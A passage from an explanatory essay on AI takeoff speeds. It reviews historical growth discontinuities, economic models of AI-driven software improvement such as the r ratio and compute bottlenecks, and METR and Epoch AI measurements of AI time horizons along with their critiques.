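The main rival to Hanson's theory is that growth sped up continuously, because a larger economy supports more people, who have more ideas. Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little evidence for such a long-standing trend, and thought a single change around the Industrial Revolution fitted the data at least as well. He also found most of the early data extremely unreliable. One widely used set of figures, for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, seems to come from a single speculative paragraph in an old book. This weakens Hanson's theory too, because only figures like these can show whether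 growth was steady under farming. According to a long reply to Garfinkel, three separate growth rates also fit terribly after 1500, the period with the best data.

In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky sees no strong reason why growth periods should follow a regular pattern, but accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a best guess. On either theory, growth has sped up enormously at least once, so it seems safe to say it could again. But two changes of speed are too few to predict the timing or size of a third.

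### How much of this applies to AI

Measuring jumps in years makes them look small when a technology is improving quickly. If the length of task that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every seven months, as it did between 2019 and 2025, a sudden jump from one hour of work to 35 hours would equal only three years of progress, and AI Impacts wouldn't count it. A ten-year jump would go from one hour to about seventy working years. A commenter on Sempere's post calculated that even a secret trillion-dollar AI project, at a time when the largest projects cost about $100 million, would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend. Even if ten-year jumps are very rare in AI, people could still face steps far too large to prepare for.

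It is also unclear which measure of AI matters. Another commenter pointed out that the language model GPT-3 could have been on trend at predicting text but still have jumped ahead in writing code or in common sense. A jump in any strategically important ability might be enough to cause trouble. If there were ten such abilities, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a jump per year, the chance of at least one jump would be about 1% per year. Real abilities tend to improve together, so the true figure would probably be lower. A third commenter objected that progress that looks smooth on a graph drawn years later can still seem sudden to people who weren't following the field, as when European ships that had grown larger over centuries surprised the Aztecs.

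The biggest difference is that AI can help with its own research. None of the ten large jumps involved a technology that did this to any great extent. Printing comes closer, because books spread the knowledge that people use to invent things. AI Impacts found no clear jump from printing, but the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43. Sempere accepted that the base rates might hold only while humans do the research.

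Farming and industry are better comparisons, since both allowed the economy to support more people and try more new ideas. But they are only two cases, and in both the extra ideas came from humans, who take about twenty years to grow up. AI Impacts reviewed the arguments that AI is more likely to jump than other technologies and found them "uncompelling, but not decisively so". There are almost no historical cases that could test the argument from self-improvement.

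## Growth models of AI that improves AI

With so little history to go on, economists and AI researchers have used equations to work out what might happen when AI improves itself. They usually start with a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 and replace its human researchers with AI.

### The condition for acceleration

Let A be the level of AI software. A simple way to picture it is as the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run on a fixed set of computers. If better algorithms let it run twice as many, A has doubled. Let L be the amount of research effort. Software then improves at the rate

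dA/dt = c·A^φ·L^λ

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other.

The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects future progress. If φ is 1, a team of fixed size improves software by the same percentage every year. If φ is 0, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage gain shrinks each year. If φ is negative, even the absolute amount shrinks, because the team has already used up the easy ideas.

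While humans do the research, L grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. Now suppose that AI does all of it, on a fixed stock of hardware. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers, so L is proportional to A, and we can replace L with A in the equation:

dA/dt is proportional to A^(λ+φ)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ+φ−1). If that exponent is positive, growth speeds up as software improves. If it is zero, software grows exponentially, and if it is negative, growth slows down. Researchers usually express this condition as a ratio:

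r = λ/(1−φ)

Progress accelerates if r is above 1, is exponential if r equals 1, and fades if r is below 1. (This assumes φ is less than 1. Otherwise even a fixed team of humans could keep up exponential growth or better.)

The ratio is also the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. Once AI does the research, each doubling of software also doubles research effort. If that produces 1.2 further doublings of software, the next doubling takes less time than the last, and if it produces only 0.8, the next takes longer.

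For example, suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 6 months. Each doubling then takes 2^(−φ) times as long as the one before.

| φ | r | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 0 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 21 months | 121 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better, and a fairly small difference in φ determines whether they take three years or ten. But the first two doublings take between 11 and 13 months in all three cases, so somebody watching for an explosion would have trouble telling early on which case they were in.

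The ratio doesn't measure how long the first doubling takes. If it took one month instead of six, even the fading case would produce a thousandfold improvement in about 20 months. For people trying to respond, that would be worse than an accelerating case that started slowly.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that the intelligence explosion I. J. Good predicted might not happen even if AI does all the research, because ideas could get harder to find faster than the number of AI researchers grows. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort.

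### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was an early attempt to put numbers into a model of this kind. Davidson asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Most of this period comes before human-level AI, whereas Bostrom defines takeoff as starting at that point.

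Davidson split the question into distance and speed. The distance is how much more "effective compute" the later AI needs, meaning computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much, though anything from ten to a hundred million times seemed plausible. The speed depends on how quickly algorithms improve, chips get cheaper and companies increase spending on their largest training runs.

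With no help from AI, effective compute would grow about threefold a year, and crossing the gap would take 8 years. A more careful treatment of human investment lengthened this to 12 years. Letting AI automate more and more of the research and the wider economy shortened it to 5 years. Davidson then ran the model many times with different inputs, and the median fell to about 3 years, partly because AI research may be easier to automate than other work. The middle 80% of runs took between 0.8 and 12.5 years. Davidson also guessed that superintelligence would follow less than a year after full automation.

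In this model, AI's help cut the time from 12 years to 5. The model produced no jump, but that is little evidence about whether jumps will happen, because Davidson assumed that capabilities improve continuously with research effort. Yudkowsky's missing piece would break that assumption. The model also leaves out shortages of data and delays in deploying new systems. And the distance of 10,000 times, which strongly affects the result, rests on what Davidson called weak evidence from biology and machine learning.

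### Estimates of r

Davidson's later work focuses on software, because people can improve an algorithm much faster than they can build a chip factory. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Davidson (2025) asked whether progress would accelerate without new hardware once a company had fully automated its AI research. They estimated r to be between 1 and 4 by comparing how fast software had improved in several areas with how fast research effort had grown. This would make a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration from better algorithms alone, quite plausible.

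Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, arrived at a lower figure. They started with computer vision, which had the best data, and then adjusted the estimate for the situation they were interested in:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision doubled about 1.4 times per doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
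| Efficient training also produces more capable AI, which counts as extra doublings | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training, for example by fine-tuning | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers could no longer find the easy improvements that come with each larger scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

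Their final range was 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that r starts above 1. Several of these adjustments are large enough to change the answer alone. The first, based on small machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity, doubled the estimate. Without it, the final estimate of r would be about 0.6.

Other estimates also fall on both sides of 1. Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) got 0.83 from computer chess. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, got 1.26 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models. The chess figure almost exactly matches the fading case in the example above, and the vision figure the accelerating case. So whether a thousandfold improvement takes three years or ten could depend on whether AI research is more like research on computer vision or on chess programs.

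Davidson and Houlden also tried to estimate the size of the explosion. They imagined AI that could replace each researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This is 900 times as much labour, but because of duplicated work and limited computing power, they estimated that software would at first improve only about 8 times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32. One source for this estimate was a survey of five researchers.

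Davidson and Houlden then guessed that software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before it stopped improving. The human brain seems to learn with perhaps 10,000 times less computation than training such an AI would take, and it probably isn't the best possible learner. In their model, r falls steadily as software approaches its limit, so if r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after about a sixth of the doublings needed to reach that limit.

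They estimated about a 60% chance that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. They assumed that software had been responsible for half of recent progress, so a constant eightfold speed-up in software would produce four years of overall progress in one year. The three-year result therefore depends heavily on the initial speed-up, and r matters most for whether progress lasts long enough to reach the more extreme outcomes.

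Davidson and Houlden also assume that nobody pauses to understand the new systems or make sure they are safe. They warn "garbage in, garbage out" and call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Even so, the intermediate result is interesting because people who discuss intelligence explosions often expect either almost nothing or superintelligence within days.

### Capability and efficiency

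In the models so far, enough poor researchers can match one excellent researcher. Tadepalli objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

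An explosion requires quick improvement in both the range of tasks AI can do and its efficiency at them. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks in a research project and becomes a million times more efficient at them. People still have to do the other 10%, and if no task can make up for another, the project can go at most ten times faster. If instead AI learns to do every task but gets no more efficient, the laboratory has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

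Tadepalli estimated a separate version of r for each. In recent years AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient annually, while research staff at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold. That is 1.07 doublings of efficiency per doubling of staff, barely enough for an explosion.

Capability is harder to measure, since nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli used AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. On a set of software and research tasks measured by the evaluation organisation METR, this has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given how the lengths of METR's tasks are distributed, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. Tadepalli attributed 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to computing power, and got a return of 3.45, well above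 the threshold. This assumes that AI research consists of tasks much like METR's. If it contains more very long tasks, such as deciding what to work on for the next two years, capability could be a bigger obstacle than this estimate suggests.

These inputs are all uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from plausible ranges. An explosion occurred in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't. Tadepalli warns that 49% is only the share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion.

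The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than everything else combined. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress exploded, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth.

Estimates of this rate differ enormously. One, based on the falling price of running AI at a fixed level of performance, is that efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year. Another is only about 9% a year, because it counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale. The efficiency return would be about 1.4 using only the first estimate and about 0.1 using only the second. The low estimate deserves more attention than one of four sources would normally get. If most past gains came from algorithms whose benefits grew as hardware grew, much less of that progress might be available in an explosion where hardware stays fixed. Davidson and Houlden made a similar but far smaller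 adjustment.

### Experiments need computing power

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as people or AIs to think of them. A laboratory might suddenly have a million AI researchers, but without more chips, most of them may have to wait to run their experiments.

How serious this is depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula from economics, which replaces L in the first equation with a combined research effort F:

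F = [γ·K^ρ + (1−γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

K is the computing power available for research, L is labour (human or AI), and γ (gamma) is the weight on computing power. The important number is σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At exactly σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ·L^(1−γ). Suppose the weights are equal and a laboratory multiplies its labour while its computing power stays the same. Its research effort would then grow by these multiples:

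| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | just under 2 | just under 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

When σ is below 1, there is a limit to what extra labour can do, and an explosion requires φ to be above 1. But if φ were above 1, a fixed team of humans would already be producing ever faster growth, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. When σ is above 1, computing power stops mattering in the long run, and the old condition that r must be above 1 applies. When σ is exactly 1, r(1−γ) must be above 1, so if computing power has a weight of two-thirds, r must be above 3. Ho and Whitfill found that this adjustment cut the effective returns about threefold, to below 1.

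Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years. If the laboratories responded by buying much more computing power per employee, that would suggest that computing power and researchers can replace each other. This method gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ, which would make an explosion plausible.

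But the most important experiments may be those close to the size of the best current models, and these require more computing power as models grow. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at about zero when they counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power. At that value, having ten times as many researchers would not speed up progress without more experiments.

Neither estimate is very reliable. There were only 27 data points, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every laboratory in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if this ratio changed, because the assumption practically fixes the number of frontier experiments each laboratory could run.

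People who expect an explosion reply that better researchers can design more informative experiments, choose among them more carefully, and learn from small models what would happen in large ones. Davidson and Houlden also argue that growing computing power hasn't let laboratories run more near-frontier experiments, because frontier models grew just as fast. Software improved anyway, so holding computing power fixed might slow progress less than it seems. This is a good point, but the number of human researchers also grew a lot over the same period, and it's hard to tell how much progress a thousand times as many researchers could have made.

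A bottleneck can also allow a big speed-up before it takes effect. If σ is 0.5 but the weight on computing power is only 0.1, research effort is capped at 10 times its starting level instead of 2 times. Growth would not explode, but if AI research went several times faster for a year or two, attempts to make AI safe could still fail to keep up.

Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power for experiments, so any serious bottleneck in computing power would lower the 49%. Davidson and Houlden include computing power but set σ to exactly 1, which assumes an answer halfway between the two that Whitfill and Wu found.

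### Experiments in the physical world

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes a broader version of this objection. However clever an AI is, it has to test its ideas, and tests in the physical world take time. A smarter AI would waste fewer tests, but it couldn't make cells grow faster.

In Luuk's model, a researcher picks the best available idea a fraction β of the time and otherwise picks at random. If a share q of all ideas is useful, the chance of picking a useful one is β + (1−β)·q. If half of all ideas are useful, a perfect researcher (β = 1) is only 1.8 times as fast as one with β = 0.1, because random guesses often work. If one idea in a hundred is useful, the perfect researcher is about 9 times as fast. However hard the problem is, the advantage cannot exceed a factor of 10, the ratio of the two values of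 β.

So intelligence helps most in noisy fields, where most ideas lead nowhere, but progress in these fields can still be slow if tests take a long time. When Luuk simulated a physical field in which each test took 100 times as long as in a digital one, even the perfect researcher needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 in the digital field.

The limit of 10 follows almost entirely from how Luuk defines intelligence. If the ordinary researcher's β were 0.01, the limit would be 100, and we can't tell from the model which is closer to the truth. The model also uses a fixed time per test, although a very intelligent AI might invent quicker tests or replace some with simulations. The argument that physical tests set some minimum time seems right, but the model doesn't establish whether that minimum is weeks or decades.

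Luuk accepts that purely digital fields are much less limited, and AI research is mostly digital. Its slowest experiments are large training runs, which can take months. Davidson and Houlden tried a version of their model in which some software progress goes into shortening training runs, and their overall conclusion held. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that AI will quickly transform medicine or manufacturing than against the claim that it will quickly improve itself. Cunningham and colleagues similarly allow that AI could get rapidly better at optimising AI systems without getting much better at most other valuable work.

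### Missing measurements

These models have made the disagreement more precise. Someone who doubts that there will be a software intelligence explosion can now say whether they think ideas get harder to find too quickly, thought can't replace experiments, or software is already close to its limits. But the models' parameters have to be estimated from other evidence, and for most of the important ones, reasonable estimates lie on both sides of the threshold for an explosion.

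Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether AI progress had begun to sustain its own acceleration. They measured AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or hardware, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, based on how much engineers at AI companies say AI speeds up their work. By this estimate, a self-sustaining acceleration hadn't begun as of September 2026, but the figure has been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out such an acceleration in the near future.

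This is consistent with Tadepalli's 49%. Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually accelerate if recent rates of return continued, while Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough. AI might give research a modest boost now, while it can do only part of a project, and a much larger one once it can do nearly all of the work.

A low figure today is therefore only mildly reassuring. We would learn more from how fast the figure is rising, and from whether laboratories with more AI labour but the same computing power make faster progress. Ho and Whitfill suggest finding out by experiment, for example by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide their research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share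 of their technical advances AI produces.

Planning around any one model's median forecast would be a mistake until there are better data. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating such forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, and having independent researchers test the models as thoroughly as they would test climate or economic models. Independent testing matters because the same few people have built many of these models, often using each other's estimates, so agreement between two models may be weaker evidence than it appears.

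## Measured capability trends

Researchers use growth models to estimate how quickly AI will improve, based on the causes of improvement. They can also measure improvement directly by giving successive AI systems the same tasks and plotting the results against time. The best-known such plot is METR's, which shows the time horizons of successive models.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method. It used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour. Making a trading program run 30 times faster by writing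 custom code for graphics chips takes about eight hours. A program scores every attempt.

METR then timed skilled people on the same tasks. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, but did not know the specific code or project. Their more than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. On tasks longer than about a minute, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. For tasks with no usable times, it relies on an expert's estimate.

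Each AI also attempts the tasks, usually several times, and METR fits a curve of this form to its successes and failures:

p/(1−p) = (h/t)^β

Here p is the AI's chance of completing a task, t is the time the task takes a person, and β (beta) describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks about one-fifth as long as h, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

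The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI spends on them. An AI with a 50% horizon of one hour can probably do some one-hour tasks reliably and others hardly ever, rather than having an even chance on each attempt. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that when an AI tried a task repeatedly, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. If the attempts were independent, METR's formula would imply only about 60%.

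Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the points. A straight line on this scale means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR does not use release dates to calculate the horizons, so nothing in the method forces the points onto a line.

### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues estimated the seven-month doubling time for 2019 to 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models when they published, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. They noted that growth might have sped up in 2024.

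In January 2026 METR released a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. It has 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, up from 14. With it, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models, including these:

| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
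| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time was still 196 days, or a little over six months. But it was 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. Some of this apparent speed-up came from the choice of tasks. The old set had given 165 days for the period since 2023, with mostly the same models. The new set made GPT-4 look weaker and GPT-5 look stronger, which shortened the measured doubling time by about a fifth. METR had also timed people successfully on only five of the 31 longest tasks, and estimated the times for the rest.

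Within months, the new task set was also nearly too easy to measure the best models. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that by May METR had measured Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours, but cautioned that measurements at that level were noisy. When a model fails only a handful of tasks, its score depends heavily on those few and on the details of the calculation. METR (2026) said in a March note that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models.

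METR responded by adding much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the seven-month trend had continued from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025, the best models would have reached about eight hours by November 2026. An increase from one hour to 27 over those 21 months implies an average doubling time of about 4.4 months. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but the seven-month trend no longer seems to describe the best models.

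Results were weaker on tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have made models much better at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is difficult to define or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but the 3.6-month figure does not measure how fast.

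### Extrapolating to a working month

Going from a 27-hour horizon to a one-month horizon (167 working hours) takes about 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would get there in about nine months, around the end of summer 2027. At seven months per doubling, it would take about 18 months, until roughly mid-2028. Kwa and colleagues, extrapolating in early 2025, expected a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031, so even the slower projection falls before their range.

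These dates are for succeeding at half of such tasks. If the fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons persists, reaching 80% would take another 2.3 doublings, or about eight more months at the faster rate and 16 at the slower. But the 80% horizons are less reliable. METR's formula has only two adjustable numbers per model, so it can't fit the top and bottom of the curve separately, and a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon (METR 2026). Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, thinks the 80% figures are wrong by about a factor of ten.

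### Combining many benchmarks

Time horizons come from one collection of tasks, whereas Epoch AI's main index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, draws on many benchmarks. Simply averaging the percentages would be misleading, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have taken all of them. Epoch AI instead uses item response theory, a statistical method familiar from standardised tests for students. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for an index of this kind, which the group built from mathematics questions:

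p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ−b)))

Here p is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. If a model's ability is one unit above the difficulty and a is 1, p is 73%. If a is 3 at the same ability and difficulty, p is 95%.

Nobody knows these values in advance, so a computer searches for the set that best matches all the results at once. Suppose one model took an easy test and a medium one, while another took the medium test and a hard one. Their scores on the medium test make it possible to compare the two models and to estimate how much harder the hard test is than the easy one. With enough overlaps, the method can put all the models on one scale.

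The scale has no natural units, so Epoch AI set it to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, as on its main index. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critical essay from November 2026, about five points on Epoch AI's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR has tested.

Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures: its main index, METR's time horizons, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a coding benchmark. For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to some date and checked how well they predicted the following months. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity.

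Progress had clearly sped up on every measure except WeirdML. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. They began with a one-off improvement and then progressed two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves predicted the data nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact growth rate.

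WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup developers haven't focused on in recent training. This might explain why it showed no acceleration. But it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

Epoch AI can't say exactly what caused the acceleration, because within a few months developers used more reinforcement learning, used more computing power on each answer, and had models write out their reasoning. These are changes in how people train and run AI, so the acceleration isn't in itself evidence of recursive self-improvement. It looks more like the arrival of a new method, with a modest jump followed by a steeper trend. AI Impacts found the same combination, with much larger jumps, in many older technologies.

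The measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where answers are harder to check.

### How long the tasks really take

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much METR's results depend on its figures for how long tasks take humans. METR treats these figures as exact, although some tasks had few successful human attempts and others had none. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, but the horizons themselves changed far more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

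The doubling time is more robust because multiplying every horizon by 2.3 moves the whole line up without changing its slope. If the starting horizon were 2.3 times too high or too low, the date of a one-month horizon would shift by 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the faster rate. An error that grows with task length would be worse because it would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the times for those tasks are too short, and AI has improved faster than the plot shows.

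Nguyen and Fithian examined whether longer tasks are always harder for AI. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. They found, using 228 tasks and 26 AIs, that this was close to true overall, but that difficulty hardly rose for tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

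This mostly changes the estimates for models of the GPT-4 era, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and makes little difference to the strongest recent models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But the tasks they studied run only to about 30 hours, and they see no reason why longer ones should follow the same line. If difficulty has another flat stretch between 27 and 167 hours, AI might cross that range very quickly. If difficulty rises more steeply there, a one-month horizon could take much longer than 18 months.

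Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, makes the more basic complaint that the tasks are contrived and unlike real work, and argues that METR's human testers were a small, biased sample. Kwa and colleagues had acknowledged many of the problems with the tasks: a computer scores every one, mistakes rarely have lasting consequences, and the AI never has to deal with other agents. To see whether this mattered, they rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is fairly good evidence that messiness doesn't much affect the rate of improvement, at least within the range they tested.

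The evidence is less reassuring about the level of measured capability. On a small set of real fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If that held generally, a task that takes METR's testers an hour would take someone who knew the code 3 to 12 minutes.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar comparison with work inside AI companies. After an adjustment for unclear or impossible requests, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Familiarity with the code might explain a good part of these gaps, but probably not all. The essay also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's trend implies. Five months is a short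 time, but if the slower growth continues, the benchmark overstates the rate of progress as well as the level.

Outside software, the time a task takes humans may not be the right measure. Nguyen and Fithian cite other studies in which it poorly predicted whether AI would succeed at answering questions about videos and at a broad range of economically useful tasks.

### Curves that flatten

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve whose growth speeds up until an inflection point and then slows as the curve approaches a ceiling. In their fit, the inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

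A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. The best models around the inflection date had horizons of 94 minutes (o3) and 109 minutes (Grok 4) on METR's original tasks, so the curve should have levelled off at a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out within days of the last model in their data, scored 4 hours 49 minutes on the same tasks, although with a very wide confidence interval. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, with a lower bound of five. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, so the simple sigmoid has clearly failed.

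One weakness was that Ge and colleagues fitted this curve to horizons in minutes rather than to their logarithms. Missing a three-hour horizon by 10% then counts for more than missing a one-minute horizon by a factor of ten, so the last few models largely determine the curve's shape.

Their more elaborate model has held up better so far. It multiplies the base model's ability by a contribution from reasoning, and each follows its own sigmoid, with inflection points in November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning. A sigmoid can at most double after its inflection point, so under this model horizons should level off at no more than roughly twice their mid-2026 level. Horizons rose from 16 hours in May to 27 in November, which is less than a doubling, though the two measurements used different tasks.

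The next few months will test this model better. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will pass 90 hours by June 2027, far more than the model allows. METR's latest results show no sign of a slowdown, but six months is too short to rule one out.

Ge and colleagues accepted that exponential growth might continue. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a precise forecast of their own, and they have a point about the fragility. If the smooth trend comes from a succession of methods whose gains each eventually flatten, it will continue only as long as developers keep finding new ones. We can't tell from past data whether they will. Moss found that four reasonable curves fitted METR's results equally well but gave very different forecasts.

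### The problem of units

AI capability has no scale on which every step is equally large, in the way that one degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on a thermometer. Without such a scale, we can't say whether AI is improving faster than before, even with a perfect record of past scores. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, considers this difficulty fundamental.

The same progress can correctly be described as accelerating, steady or slowing, depending on how we measure it. Suppose the best model's horizon doubles each year, from one hour to two, four and eight. The yearly gains are one, two and four hours, so progress is accelerating in hours but steady in doublings. With the β of 0.86 from earlier, the best model's success rate on one-hour tasks would rise from 50% to 64%, 77% and 86%, so progress would be slowing by that measure.

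We can still usually tell which of two models is better, and we can check predictions that don't depend on the choice of units, such as whether an AI can complete half of a given set of month-long tasks by September 2027. But Epoch AI's finding that progress became two to three times as fast refers to index points, or doublings of the time horizon, per year. AI may not have become useful or dangerous two to three times as quickly.

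Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, their estimates were almost identical to METR's time horizons. So METR's plot seems to track how good models are at these tasks, even if "hours" is a slightly misleading name for the unit. But both calculations used the same tasks and similar S-shaped formulas, so their agreement is little evidence about other kinds of ability.

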